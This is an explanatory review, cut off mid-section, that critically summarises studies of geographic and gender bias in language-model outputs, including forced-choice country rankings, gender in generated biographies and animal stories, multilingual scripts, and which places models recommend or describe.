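OpenAI told Axios that research with forced-choice prompts and older models doesn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the forced-choice design suppresses ambiguity and nuance, and may also suppress the effects of attempts to reduce bias. GPT-4o-mini sometimes answered "Neither" or refused, contrary to its instructions.

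A neutral option can substantially change a model's answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Equality is an obvious answer to a question about saving lives, so the result might not carry over to questions about bread or safety. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similar effect in 24 models, which gave neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time when asked for their preferences with neutral options available.

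Forced choices also make weak preferences look strong, especially at the audit's temperature of 0.1. By the same calculation as for Japan and Canada, a 60% preference for Germany over Brazil at a temperature of 1 would become about 98% at 0.1. Germany would then almost always gain the point, just as it would with a 99% preference, so the rankings show the direction of a preference but very little about its strength.

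But the objection doesn't explain the direction of the gap between rich and poor countries. A model with no preference might choose at random or always take the first option, and neither habit would produce a consistent gap after the order was reversed. Some other habits would survive the reversal. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that models can favor options that come earlier in the alphabet, but that can hardly explain why Chad came last, since its name comes early in the alphabet.

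A more serious problem is that a ranking may not measure the quality the question names. In *Never tell an AI you’re from Naples*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) used the audit's scoring method to test four open models on European cities. All four put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top for intelligence and Naples, Marseille and Sofia near the bottom. But when asked for the "most stupid" cities, only Google's Gemma 3 tended to reverse its ranking. Two of the models, Lucie and PLLuM, put Stockholm or Vienna first for almost anything, including a made-up word. Their rankings seem to reflect a general tendency to pick certain city names more than an association with intelligence.

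*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models between July and September 2024 with 100 questions, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK when nothing else distinguished them. Each model's score is the share of its answers that chose a side, multiplied by ten, so refusals and neutral answers count in the model's favor. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, GPT-4o 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5.

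That score measures how willing a model is to choose, not whether it favors one option. A model that picked India half the time and the UK half the time would score 10, the worst possible result. Many of the prompts also demanded a one-word answer, so a high score partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. Each model answered each question only once, which leaves a margin of error of nearly one point either way around a score of 2.5, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Mistral 7B, which scored 2.6, is too small to be meaningful.

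### Whether the bias can be corrected

Kerche and colleagues conclude that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". They argue that models learn from centuries of uneven documentation, so better data or fairness measures may reduce the harm but can't remove its cause. No training text represents every place equally, so some bias will probably always remain.

The audit examined one model over three months and tested no corrections, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim that correction is impossible. Its refusal rates suggest that training can change which comparisons a model makes. In the study by Manvi and colleagues, the most biased model scored six times as high as the least biased, a larger difference than one would expect if the bias were intrinsic. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias often led models to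 treat two countries as equal, though not consistently across models and country pairs.

GPT-4 Turbo's hidden ratings support a narrower version of the claim. Its answers had become nearly even, but the probabilities behind them still correlated with prosperity, so a company might correct what a model writes without removing the association. That association could still affect tasks that require a choice, such as ranking job applicants from different cities. When asked which country has smarter people, though, a model can avoid the bias by declining to choose, which the audit's instructions did not allow.

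## Stories and biographies that leave gender open

A fixed-choice test limits a model to the answers listed. When the model writes a story freely, it can make a character a woman, a man or a non-binary person, or never reveal the character's gender. Researchers then identify the gender from the text, usually from pronouns, titles or names.

Recent models' English biographies of workers are mostly about women, but their English stories include hardly any female animals. The characters in their Hindi and Yoruba film and video scripts are mostly men.

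### Women in most of the biographies

Mickel and colleagues used two prompts for each of 63 occupations. One asked for a "persona" of, say, an engineer, and the other asked the model to describe an engineer as if writing a biography. They ran every prompt 100 times on each of three models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

A program assigned a gender to each text by comparing the number of female words, such as "she", "her" and "Ms.", with the number of male ones. If the text contained a term such as "non-binary", the program also took "they" and "their" into account. When the prompt had specified a gender, the program identified it correctly more than 99.6% of the time. On the open prompts, it could assign a gender to 98% of Llama's texts and 94% of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 80% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers dropped the texts it could not classify from the results.

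Women were the majority on average, even in jobs that men dominate in the US workforce. The two newer models produced a larger share of women than GPT-3.5, which still gave many male-dominated jobs only a small share. In female-dominated jobs, the share of women was often 90% to 100%. The researchers suspect that the companies tried to correct an older bias towards men. If so, the companies seem to have aimed for more women rather than equal numbers, because the share of women did not fall where it was already high.

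The gender split hardly changed for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters, who remained mostly male. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote no non-binary people in any job, and GPT-4o-mini wrote none in 35 of the 63. Non-binary people exceeded 1.6%, their share of the US population, in only 12 of the jobs GPT-4o-mini wrote about.

The paper overstates its precision. It reports standard errors below 0.3 percentage points for every job, but with 200 texts the standard error for an evenly divided job is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The reported errors seem to come from dividing by 200 instead of its square root. The difference matters when comparing single jobs, but not for an average over 63 jobs.

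In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen and colleagues found the same lean when they inferred gender from characters' names. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story and the full name of its main character, who had one of 106 jobs. Each model wrote 75 stories per job. A program inferred gender from the names rather than from pronouns because some stories were in the first person and others had several characters. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 jobs and male in only five.

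Despite this shift, the models ranked the jobs in a stereotypical order. Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For all ten models, tau was higher with people's ratings of how male each job seems than with the actual gender makeup of the workforce, though the difference was sometimes small. GPT-4o scored 0.57 and 0.54, so its ranking agreed with the ratings on about 78% of pairs and with the workforce on about 77%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were about 73% and 67%.

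An average over many jobs can also hide how little a model varies within one job. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, collected over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 jobs from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. They did not specify a gender but required the models to fill in a gender field. The models tended to give each job a single dominant gender, so a modest majority in the workforce could become a near-total one in the profiles.

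Models also reuse the same characters. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that 88% of 20,000 stories by four current models contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. If a model reuses a few names, the gender balance of its stories depends largely on which names those are.

### How the women and men differed

Mickel and colleagues then compared how the models described women and men. They needed 100 texts about each gender per job and prompt, which took about 1,000 attempts on average because the models favored one gender so heavily. They skipped any job in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts, which left fewer than 36 of the 63 jobs.

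The researchers first looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender. Suppose "mentor" appears 40 times in the women's biographies and 20 times in the same amount of text about men. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 2, or 0.69, and its standard error is about √(1/40 + 1/20), or 0.27. Dividing the logarithm by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.5, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so "mentor" counts as a marker of women. With counts of 4 and 2, the z-score would be only 0.8. The actual method also adds background counts from ordinary English and from the generated texts, which stops words like "the" from passing the threshold.

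Next, the researchers asked the same models for biographies with the gender specified in the prompt, and extracted the marked words from those to make one reference list for women and another for men. They could then check whether the women a model wrote about when the prompt left gender open resembled those it wrote about when asked for a woman.

To compare the lists, they used the numbers that word2vec assigns to each word. The cosine distance between two words is 0 when their numbers point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For a list C and a reference list T, the Chamfer distance is the average distance from each word in C to the nearest word in T:

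CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t)

The bias score is the words' distance to the women's reference list minus their distance to the men's. A negative score means the words are closer to the women's list.

Here is an example using the marked words for GPT-4o-mini's engineers, with invented distances. The women's marked words include "empowered" and "young". The women's reference list includes "awards" and "underserved", and the men's includes "tackling" and "venture". Suppose "empowered" is 0.6 from the nearest word on the women's list and 0.8 from the nearest word on the men's, while "young" is 0.7 from both. The average distances are 0.65 and 0.75, so the women's score is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. If the men's marked words, "startup" and "technical", are on average 0.8 from the women's list and 0.5 from the men's, the men's score is +0.30.

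In every job and model tested, the words describing women were closer to the women's reference list than the words describing men were. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote more women than GPT-3.5, also described them in a more distinctively female way. Its words were closer to the reference lists than GPT-3.5's, though the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03 for women and 0.04 for men).

Names may account for part of the gap. The researchers removed pronouns before computing the score, but they don't mention removing names, and their lists for software engineers include "Ava", "Alice", "Lucas" and "Nathaniel". Word2vec gives women's names similar vectors, so two lists containing them could seem similar even if the biographies described everyone the same way.

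A further analysis did exclude names. The researchers sorted the marked words into 1,500 groups of similar meaning and found that 90% of the groups were at least 50% more common for one gender. A group whose words stood out in a single job would qualify automatically, which makes this figure less striking. Thirty groups met this threshold and also appeared in at least three jobs for every model. Those for women included words related to empathy, yoga, inspiration, awards, passion, diversity and advocacy, while one of those for men concerned sports. One group contained "woman" and "female", but no group contained the male equivalents, which suggests that the models still treat men as the norm and mention when someone is a woman.

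Many of the words associated with women are compliments. Mickel and colleagues argue that these can still do harm, because calling women "inspirational" implies that they succeed by individual effort in spite of unfair institutions, and always portraying them as advocates for diversity makes them seem responsible for fixing those institutions. This is plausible, but the study has no human baseline. Biographies of real female engineers may also mention diversity work more often than those of male engineers, and a comparison would show whether the models exaggerate the difference.

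### Almost no female animals

Animal stories give a very different result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue the line "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the place (river, farm, kitchen or store). Each model wrote 50 stories for every combination of animal and place at each of two or three temperatures, for a total of 23,800 stories.

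A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal. Overall, 40.6% of the animals were masculine, 2.2% were feminine, and 38.2% had neutral pronouns, nearly always "it". In the other 19% of stories, the model used no pronoun for the animal and repeated a phrase such as "the pig". The table combines the neutral and no-pronoun categories. Its final column is calculated from the others and leaves out the animals without a gender.

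| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
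| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

More than half of the feminine animals were cats. Each animal had 3,400 stories, but only 43 rabbits, 19 dogs and eight bears were feminine. The kitchen stories, whose setting the researchers chose partly for its domestic associations, had a smaller share of feminine animals (1.8%) than the river stories (2.8%). Sampling temperature made little difference.

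The true number of feminine animals may be even lower. When the researchers checked 200 stories by hand, about one in five of those the program had labelled feminine were not.

### Which stories to count

The same stories can show a mild or an extreme bias, depending on the denominator. The animal is masculine in 40.6% of all the stories, but in 95% of those that give it a gender (9,673 of 10,186). The first figure measures how often a reader meets a male animal, and the second measures how often the model makes the animal male when it specifies a gender.

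The human stories come from an earlier survey by the data journalism outlet *The Pudding*, in which 1,327 people continued the same line. Their animals were also mostly male, but by about three to one rather than nineteen to one.

The survey used only the river, so its results are best compared with the models' river stories. In those, the models used masculine pronouns less often than people did (31.6% against 39.8%) and feminine pronouns far less often (2.8% against 13.4%, a factor of 4.8). Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character, but they compare people's river stories with the models' stories from all four places. The factor of 4.8 still exceeds the threshold of three that the study of geographical erasure used for countries.

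Replacing gendered pronouns with neutral words at random would not explain why the models wrote so few female animals. If the models had imagined the same characters as people did, about a quarter of the animals they gendered would have been feminine. They gave a gender to 34.4% of their river animals, so about 8.7% of all the animals should have been feminine, but only 2.8% were. Compared with people, the models wrote 21% fewer masculine animals and 79% fewer feminine ones. Either neutral wording replaces feminine pronouns much more often than masculine ones, or the models imagine male animals more often than people do.

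The human baseline has weaknesses. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding* who chose to take part, with a chance of winning merchandise, so they don't represent people in general or children's authors. Of those who gave their gender, 56% were women. The survey's instructions also mentioned a study of "predictive tendencies", which the models' prompt left out. A more typical group of writers might produce fewer female animals, which would narrow the gap between people and models.

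### Four countries and five languages

English prompts can miss a bias that appears in other languages. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) first collected a human baseline by asking 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs 22 roles in their country. The roles were 12 occupations, such as engineer and cook, and 10 household activities, such as playing with children. Answers ran from −2 for "almost always" men to +2 for "almost always" women.

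The researchers recruited the respondents through Facebook advertisements, and only 30 respondents were American. The answers still closely matched official figures for the 12 American occupations (correlation 0.95). In India, the correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs but only 0.42 overall, perhaps because official surveys undercount women's informal work.

Eight models then answered the survey question directly. In a separate task, they wrote a script or other media content from a prompt that did not mention gender, such as a request for a short video about an Indian person working as a doctor. The models were GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models and three models adapted to Indian or African languages. GPT-4o-mini identified the main character's gender in each script, which scored −2 for a man, +2 for a woman and 0 if the gender was unclear.

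When asked directly, the models roughly reproduced the local answers, with an average correlation with the survey of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The scripts matched the survey less well and shifted towards men by 0.72 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). The scale spans four points, so this is a shift of 18 percentage points in the male share if "most often men" means 75% male, as the researchers assume. Part of the shift comes from the scoring, since a script can only score −2, 0 or +2. Reducing the direct answers to the same three scores left about three quarters of the effect.

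| Prompt language and country | Male share when asked directly | Male share in scripts | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 51% | 84% | −1.36 |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 39% | 72% | −1.27 |
| Swahili, Kenya | 47% | 62% | −0.64 |
| English, United States | 41% | 51% | −0.44 |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 41% | 50% | −0.39 |
| English, Kenya | 45% | 51% | −0.37 |
| English, Nigeria | 43% | 51% | −0.30 |
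| English, India | 47% | 51% | −0.23 |

The last four shifts in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and the American one is borderline after correcting for the number of tests. The English scripts were about half male, so they were hardly biased by a standard of equal shares. They count as a shift towards men only because the same models' direct answers leaned towards women.

The male share of the English scripts is exactly 51.3% for all four nationalities. This suggests that the researchers pooled those scripts. If so, the table can't be used to check whether the character's nationality made a difference. The paper's overall figure of 66% male is close to the average for the four local languages (67%), so readers can probably learn little from it about English.

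The scripts gave men many of the roles that the models had described as female. Men's share of people playing with children, for example, rose from 17% to 63%, and their share of primary school teachers rose from 7% to 38%. Their share of university teachers also rose. But men's share of doctors fell from 70% to 58%, their share of legislators fell from 86% to 66%, and their share of engineers fell too. The largest shift was for cooks, but that figure needs particular caution because, as the paper notes, the Yoruba prompt confused "cook" with "police officer".

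The wording of the prompts might explain some differences between the languages. The sample Hindi prompt refers to the character with a grammatically masculine word for "person" and a masculine verb form, which could make a model more likely to write about a man. The sample Hausa prompt is about several Nigerians working as doctors, and a story about a group scores 0, which would pull the male share towards 50% and could hide a shift. Grammar is a less likely explanation in Yoruba and Swahili, whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she".

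The lack of gendered pronouns also makes the results harder to interpret. In a check of 160 scripts, two human readers both saw a definite gender in only 71. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 69 of those. But many of the other scripts were ambiguous, and the model's own guesses about gender may have influenced their scores.

### Jobs, animals or language

One explanation for the conflict is that companies have trained their models to include more women in jobs but have not thought about animals. Finkley and colleagues chose animal stories partly because they expected this. They point to Laura Spillner's 2024 study of ChatGPT's stories, subtitled "Hairdressers Are Female, but so Are Doctors", which found too many women both in jobs that women dominate and in some that men dominate, such as medicine.

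GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well. In the job stories by Chen and colleagues, its share of male characters was on average 19 percentage points below the male share of the US workforce. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked the same model for simple stories that a child could understand, without specifying a job or any other trait. About 72% of the gendered words and names in those stories were male. In the animal stories, 93% of GPT-4o's gendered characters were masculine. All three tests were in English, so language can't explain why the model leaned female in the first and male in the other two. However, the measures differ, since Masoudian and colleagues counted every gendered word in a story, including those for minor characters.

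OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows a similar contrast. Gadhia and colleagues asked the 7B version for stories about workers after each stage of training. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the characters had been female before post-training, about 76% would be female after the third stage. In the animal stories, the finished 7B model still wrote 3.6 masculine characters for every feminine one.

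However, even before any post-training, OLMo 3 gave nearly all of 84 jobs a higher female share than they have in the US workforce. Deliberate correction during post-training can't have created this lean, although it may have strengthened it. Chen and colleagues attribute the female majority to post-training partly because GPT-2 XL, which predates post-training, wrote 82% male characters. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and learned from older text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A female majority also doesn't always depend on jobs, since the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories about people who create artificial humans had more female than male characters.

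The models' skew toward male animals may come simply from the books that people have written. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that children's books skew male more strongly among animals than among humans. Over the twentieth century, female human characters became more common in these books, but female animals did not. A model that learned from such books would write mostly male animals unless something corrected it. This could explain the direction of the skew, but not why the models wrote even fewer female animals than *The Pudding*'s readers did.

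Kazemi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the scripts. In content analyses of film and television, male characters outnumber female ones by about three to one, and the models may have learned that pattern along with the format. A result from one of the adapted models supports the idea that training text matters. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model trained on conversations mainly with pregnant women and new mothers, was the only one of the eight to shift towards women (by 0.26 points). N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same base, shifted towards men by 0.75. However, the researchers tested the two models in different languages, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

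Language clearly mattered in the four-country study, where requests for the same roles produced mostly men in Hindi but about equal numbers of men and women in English. But language can't explain the whole conflict, because even the English scripts were about half male, while the job stories in Chen and colleagues' study were mostly about women. The two studies also used different models, roles and kinds of text, and neither varied these one at a time. If post-training did make models write about women in jobs more often, it may have done so mainly in English, which would fit both results. No study has yet tested this by giving one model the same job prompts in several languages before and after post-training.

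### The dispute over neutral wording

Finkley and colleagues regard neutral wording as part of the problem. They suspect that companies encourage models to avoid gender because this looks fair. Tarleton Gillespie reached a similar conclusion in the 2024 article *Generative AI and the Politics of Visibility*, which reports that models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving a gender to an ambiguous character. Neither Gillespie nor Finkley's team had access to the companies' training methods.

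One objection to avoiding gender is that it erases women and minorities but not men. On this view, people need to see characters like themselves, and others need to see them too, because visibility signals that a group belongs in public life. If a model calls the character "it" in half of its responses and "he" in most of the rest, it can appear balanced in a count of masculine characters while offering a child almost no heroines.

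Neutral wording also has good arguments in its favor. If a request doesn't specify a gender, a neutral answer adds no assumption and leaves the reader free to imagine the character. "It" is also an ordinary English word for an animal, and people gave no gender to 46.7% of the animals they wrote about. Neutral language can include non-binary people, whom a choice between "he" and "she" leaves out. Finkley and colleagues accept much of this and welcome the wider move towards neutral language, but they don't think these stories contribute to it. Calling a talking pig "it" does little to represent non-binary people, and only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal.

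The case for leaving gender open is stronger for real people than for invented characters, because a model that guesses a real person's gender, for example when summarising their email, can be wrong. *ProText* (2026), a test of how models rewrite texts, found errors in which a model assigned a gender to a writer who had never stated one. Neutral wording would have avoided these errors.

But neutral wording is fair only if a model applies it evenly. In the rewritten texts that *ProText* examined, a model sometimes replaced "he" with neutral words when a man had a stereotypically female job, or a job not strongly associated with either gender, but not when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Readers might therefore see nurses identified as women but not as men. The paper gives only a few examples, so it doesn't show how common this is.

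Gender-neutral prompts also don't guarantee that models will represent people other than men and women. The 22 models tested in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* never used newer pronouns such as "xe" unless the prompt included them.

The animal stories don't establish that neutrality makes the bias worse, because the six models show no clear relationship between the two. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the largest feminine share among its gendered animals (22%), while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the smallest (3%). Mistral Medium was an exception to this pattern, since it was highly neutral but wrote only nine feminine animals in 4,200 stories.

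Giving every animal a gender would not help much either. If the models had done so in the same 95 to 5 proportion, the feminine share would have risen from 2.2% to about 5%, but the masculine share from 40.6% to about 95%. Finkley and colleagues therefore want models to spread their characters more evenly across masculine, feminine, non-binary and ambiguous ones, rather than simply stop using neutral language. They also want audits to report neutral characters separately.

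Researchers could test whether training for neutrality removes female characters in particular by comparing animal stories from the same model before and after each stage of post-training. If feminine pronouns disappeared faster than masculine ones as "it" became more common, the charge of erasure would be much stronger. OLMo 3 would be suitable, since the Allen Institute has released the version from every stage.

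## Places in generated stories, descriptions and answers

When a language model writes at length, it can treat places unfairly in three ways. It can keep choosing the same ones, write vaguer or gloomier text about poor countries than about rich ones, or answer as though one country's laws and customs applied everywhere. One-word questions and pairwise ratings give some evidence of these problems, but they don't measure how common the problems are in longer text.

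### Where stories are set

Hardly anyone has counted the cities and countries in which models set their stories. Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, call the spatial side of AI fiction largely unexplored. Their study sorts sentences by the kind of space they describe, not by place name, so it doesn't show where the stories are set. In the first 15 sentences of English stories, about 47% of GPT-4.1's sentences conveyed a place through mood or the senses, compared with 19% in novels from 1800 to 1920.

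Many stories may not name a city. Of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected with prompts such as "Write a story", 51% featured a lighthouse, about 21% a village and 10% an attic. The word "lighthouse" was roughly 550 times as frequent as in recent English novels. But the method favored generic words. A program extracted the settings from each story, and the researchers split them into single words and kept one per story, the word most common across all the stories. They would have kept "village" for a story set in "a village near Lagos".

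Naming a country in the prompt doesn't necessarily make the setting more specific. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries in January 2025, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In a typical story, someone lives in or returns to a small town or village and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The stories differ mostly in their national symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine. Rettberg and Wigers relied on word counts and a close reading of a few countries' stories, so they give no figure for how many were set in a village. Asking for a "Norwegian story" may also produce more national symbols than asking for a story set in Norway.

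### Counting places, and what to compare the counts with

The simplest way to count places is to search the text for country names and nationalities. This produces many errors, because "Jordan" may be a basketball player and "Mexican" may describe a meal. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) checked the method against 611 stories they had labelled by hand. When it assigned a nationality to a story's secondary character, it was right only 59% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 Mini that they had trained on 200 examples was right 98% of the time and missed very few cases.

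Researchers also have to match cities to countries, such as Cairo to Egypt. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, matched each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, and took the country from there. Different names for the same place also have to be merged. One published table of countries lists Czechia and the Czech Republic separately and includes the US states of Indiana and Colorado.

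That table comes from *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), one of the few studies to report where a model's invented people live. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B wrote 93,312 profiles and gave each person a plausible country or region. It placed 17.5% of the people in the United States, 8.7% in Poland, 3.3% in India and 0.23% in China.

India has about 18% of the world's people, and the profiles under-represent it by a factor of more than five. China has about 17% and is under-represented by a factor of about 75. Both factors exceed three, the threshold for geographical erasure. The United States' share of the profiles is roughly four times its share of the world's population, and Poland's is nearly 20 times.

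However, population isn't quite the right baseline. Each profile had to fit a different combination of ten cultural values, such as religiosity and national pride, and Greco and colleagues used every possible combination once. Real people aren't spread evenly across those combinations, so even a model with perfect information about every country wouldn't match each country's share of world population. Very few combinations led the model to choose China, which is odd for such a large and varied country, but the count doesn't measure how often the model would choose China if it weren't given a set of values to fit.

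News coverage is another possible baseline. Faisal and Anastasopoulos compared text from two early models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, with recent news articles. In all eight languages, the ten most-mentioned countries took a larger share of the generated text than of the news. News already concentrates on powerful countries, so the models seem to have increased an existing skew. But the prompts named countries, and the researchers also boosted the parts of each model that respond to particular countries, so the result may not apply to ordinary writing. An audit of cities, *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026), uses three population baselines.

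### The same cities and restaurants

Travel advice is easier to count than fiction because every answer names a place. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) examines 280 answers from Google's PaLM 2 to requests that mentioned one of seven interests and asked which city to visit. The model's recommendations in Northern Europe, a region that includes Britain, were always London, and 94% of those in Western Europe were Paris. It recommended Northern Africa less often but named five cities there, including Marrakech. Counting only regions would not have shown how few European cities the model recommended.

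Models may also recommend popular places when users ask for less popular ones. In *SynthTRIPs* (2025), on average 79% of the cities a model recommended were highly popular destinations. When users specifically wanted less popular cities, the figure was still 77%. This comparison needs no outside baseline, because the two requests should have produced different answers whatever the right share of popular cities is.

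*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) compares how often regions appear in a model's top five recommendations, including those for weekend getaway cities. A ratio of 14 means that one region appears 14 times as often as another. The statistical test treats a ratio of 1, or equal shares, as unbiased. Because some regions have more well-known companies or destinations, the researchers checked separately whether real-world dominance could explain the gaps, and concluded that it could not by itself.

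The same concentration appears within cities. For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly a million requests for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of five US cities. The models sometimes invented restaurants, mostly in neighborhoods with less information online, but they almost never did so when the prompt included a list of real ones. Even with the list, 41.5% of the restaurants never received a recommendation, and all five models overlooked nearly a fifth.

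The first figure is presumably an average for one model. If each model had overlooked 41.5% of restaurants independently, all five would have overlooked 0.415⁵, or about 1.2%. The actual share was about 16 times that, so the models largely overlook the same restaurants, and a user who tries a second chatbot will often get no new suggestions. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since no model should recommend a bad restaurant.

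### Thinner text about poorer countries

Even when a prompt specifies where to set a story, a model may have much less information about some places than others. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) focused on this question in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, testing GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They drew up to 25 cities, towns and villages at random from each of 190 countries, repeated the draw twice, and put the names into prompts such as "Write a story of a family from [LOCATION]" and "Help me plan a 3-day trip to [LOCATION]". This produced about 200,000 stories and 100,000 pieces of travel advice.

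The researchers scored each place's texts for uniqueness, which depends on how rare the words are. If N is the number of responses and n(w) is the number that contain the word w, then:

rarity(w) = N / n(w)

A text's score is the average rarity of its words, excluding very common ones such as "the", and a place's score is the average over its texts. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, and every word in a 200-word itinerary appears in half of them. Each word has a rarity of 1,000 / 500 = 2, so the itinerary scores 2. Replacing one word with the name of a local dish that appears in no other response raises the score to (199 × 2 + 1,000) / 200, or about 7.

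A few rare words can therefore dominate the score. In the usual version of this formula, which takes the logarithm of the rarity, the local dish would have raised the score by less than 5%. A description of daily life in Râchaïya el Ouadi, Lebanon, scored only 24, although it mentioned the Bekaa Valley, Mount Hermon and a historic fortress. One of Marino, Italy, scored 1,296, helped by words such as "porchetta". The Italian text is more specific, but the 54-fold gap in scores exaggerates the difference.

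The researchers measured detail by counting the names of places and buildings in each text. They also had GPT-4 judge whether each story expressed joy, sadness or hardship. The table shows how these measures correlated across countries with GDP per person and with how often each country's name appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each range covers the five models.

| Measure | Correlation with GDP per person | Correlation with mentions in the Pile |
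|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness of travel advice | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Uniqueness of stories | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Place names in travel advice | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Place names in stories | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Stories with hardship | −0.54 to −0.38 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Stories with sadness | −0.45 to −0.28 | −0.17 to −0.10 |

Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa scored 37% to 43% lower on uniqueness than advice for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America named about twice as many places as stories set in sub-Saharan Africa. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

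National wealth explains only part of the variation between countries, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of it (0.39²). India isn't a rich country, yet its uniqueness scores were among the highest for every model, along with those of Italy, Japan and the United States. Uniqueness correlated more strongly with how often the Pile mentions a country than with GDP, so a shortage of text about a country may matter more than its poverty. Hardship correlated much more strongly with GDP than with mentions, which suggests that it depends on what people write about a country rather than how much. The researchers didn't put both factors into one statistical model, which would have separated their effects better.

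Neither uniqueness nor the number of place names measures accuracy, and an invented landmark raises both. Chen and colleagues found that models invent more restaurants in poorly documented places. If the same is true of landmarks, the true gap in useful detail could be larger than the measured one.

The results for hardship are harder to judge. Hardship appeared in 47% of stories set in sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those set in North America, while about 99% of all the stories expressed some joy. Life is harder on average in poorer countries, so it would be strange to aim for equal shares. Rettberg and Wigers criticize GPT-4o-mini for the opposite problem, replacing real conflict in its stories with nostalgia and reconciliation. Comparison with stories by local writers would help show whether a model writes too much hardship or too little, but neither study collected any.

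A text can also be detailed but one-sided. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* calls this simplification and looks for it in descriptions of 50 cities by PaLM, an earlier Google model. Ratings from December 2022 recorded themes such as culture and the economy, and the balance between them differed by continent. If a model describes one city through its music and another only through its industry, readers get a narrower picture of the second, even if the descriptions are equally long. However, the sample has only about ten cities per continent, and cities differ in what they are known for.

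### American answers to questions in other languages

The correct answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) collected 44 questions like this, on subjects such as laws, dates and measurements, and had them translated into 12 languages. Annotators gave the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, for a total of 2,156 answers. The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without saying where the user was.

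Their score for US bias covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share

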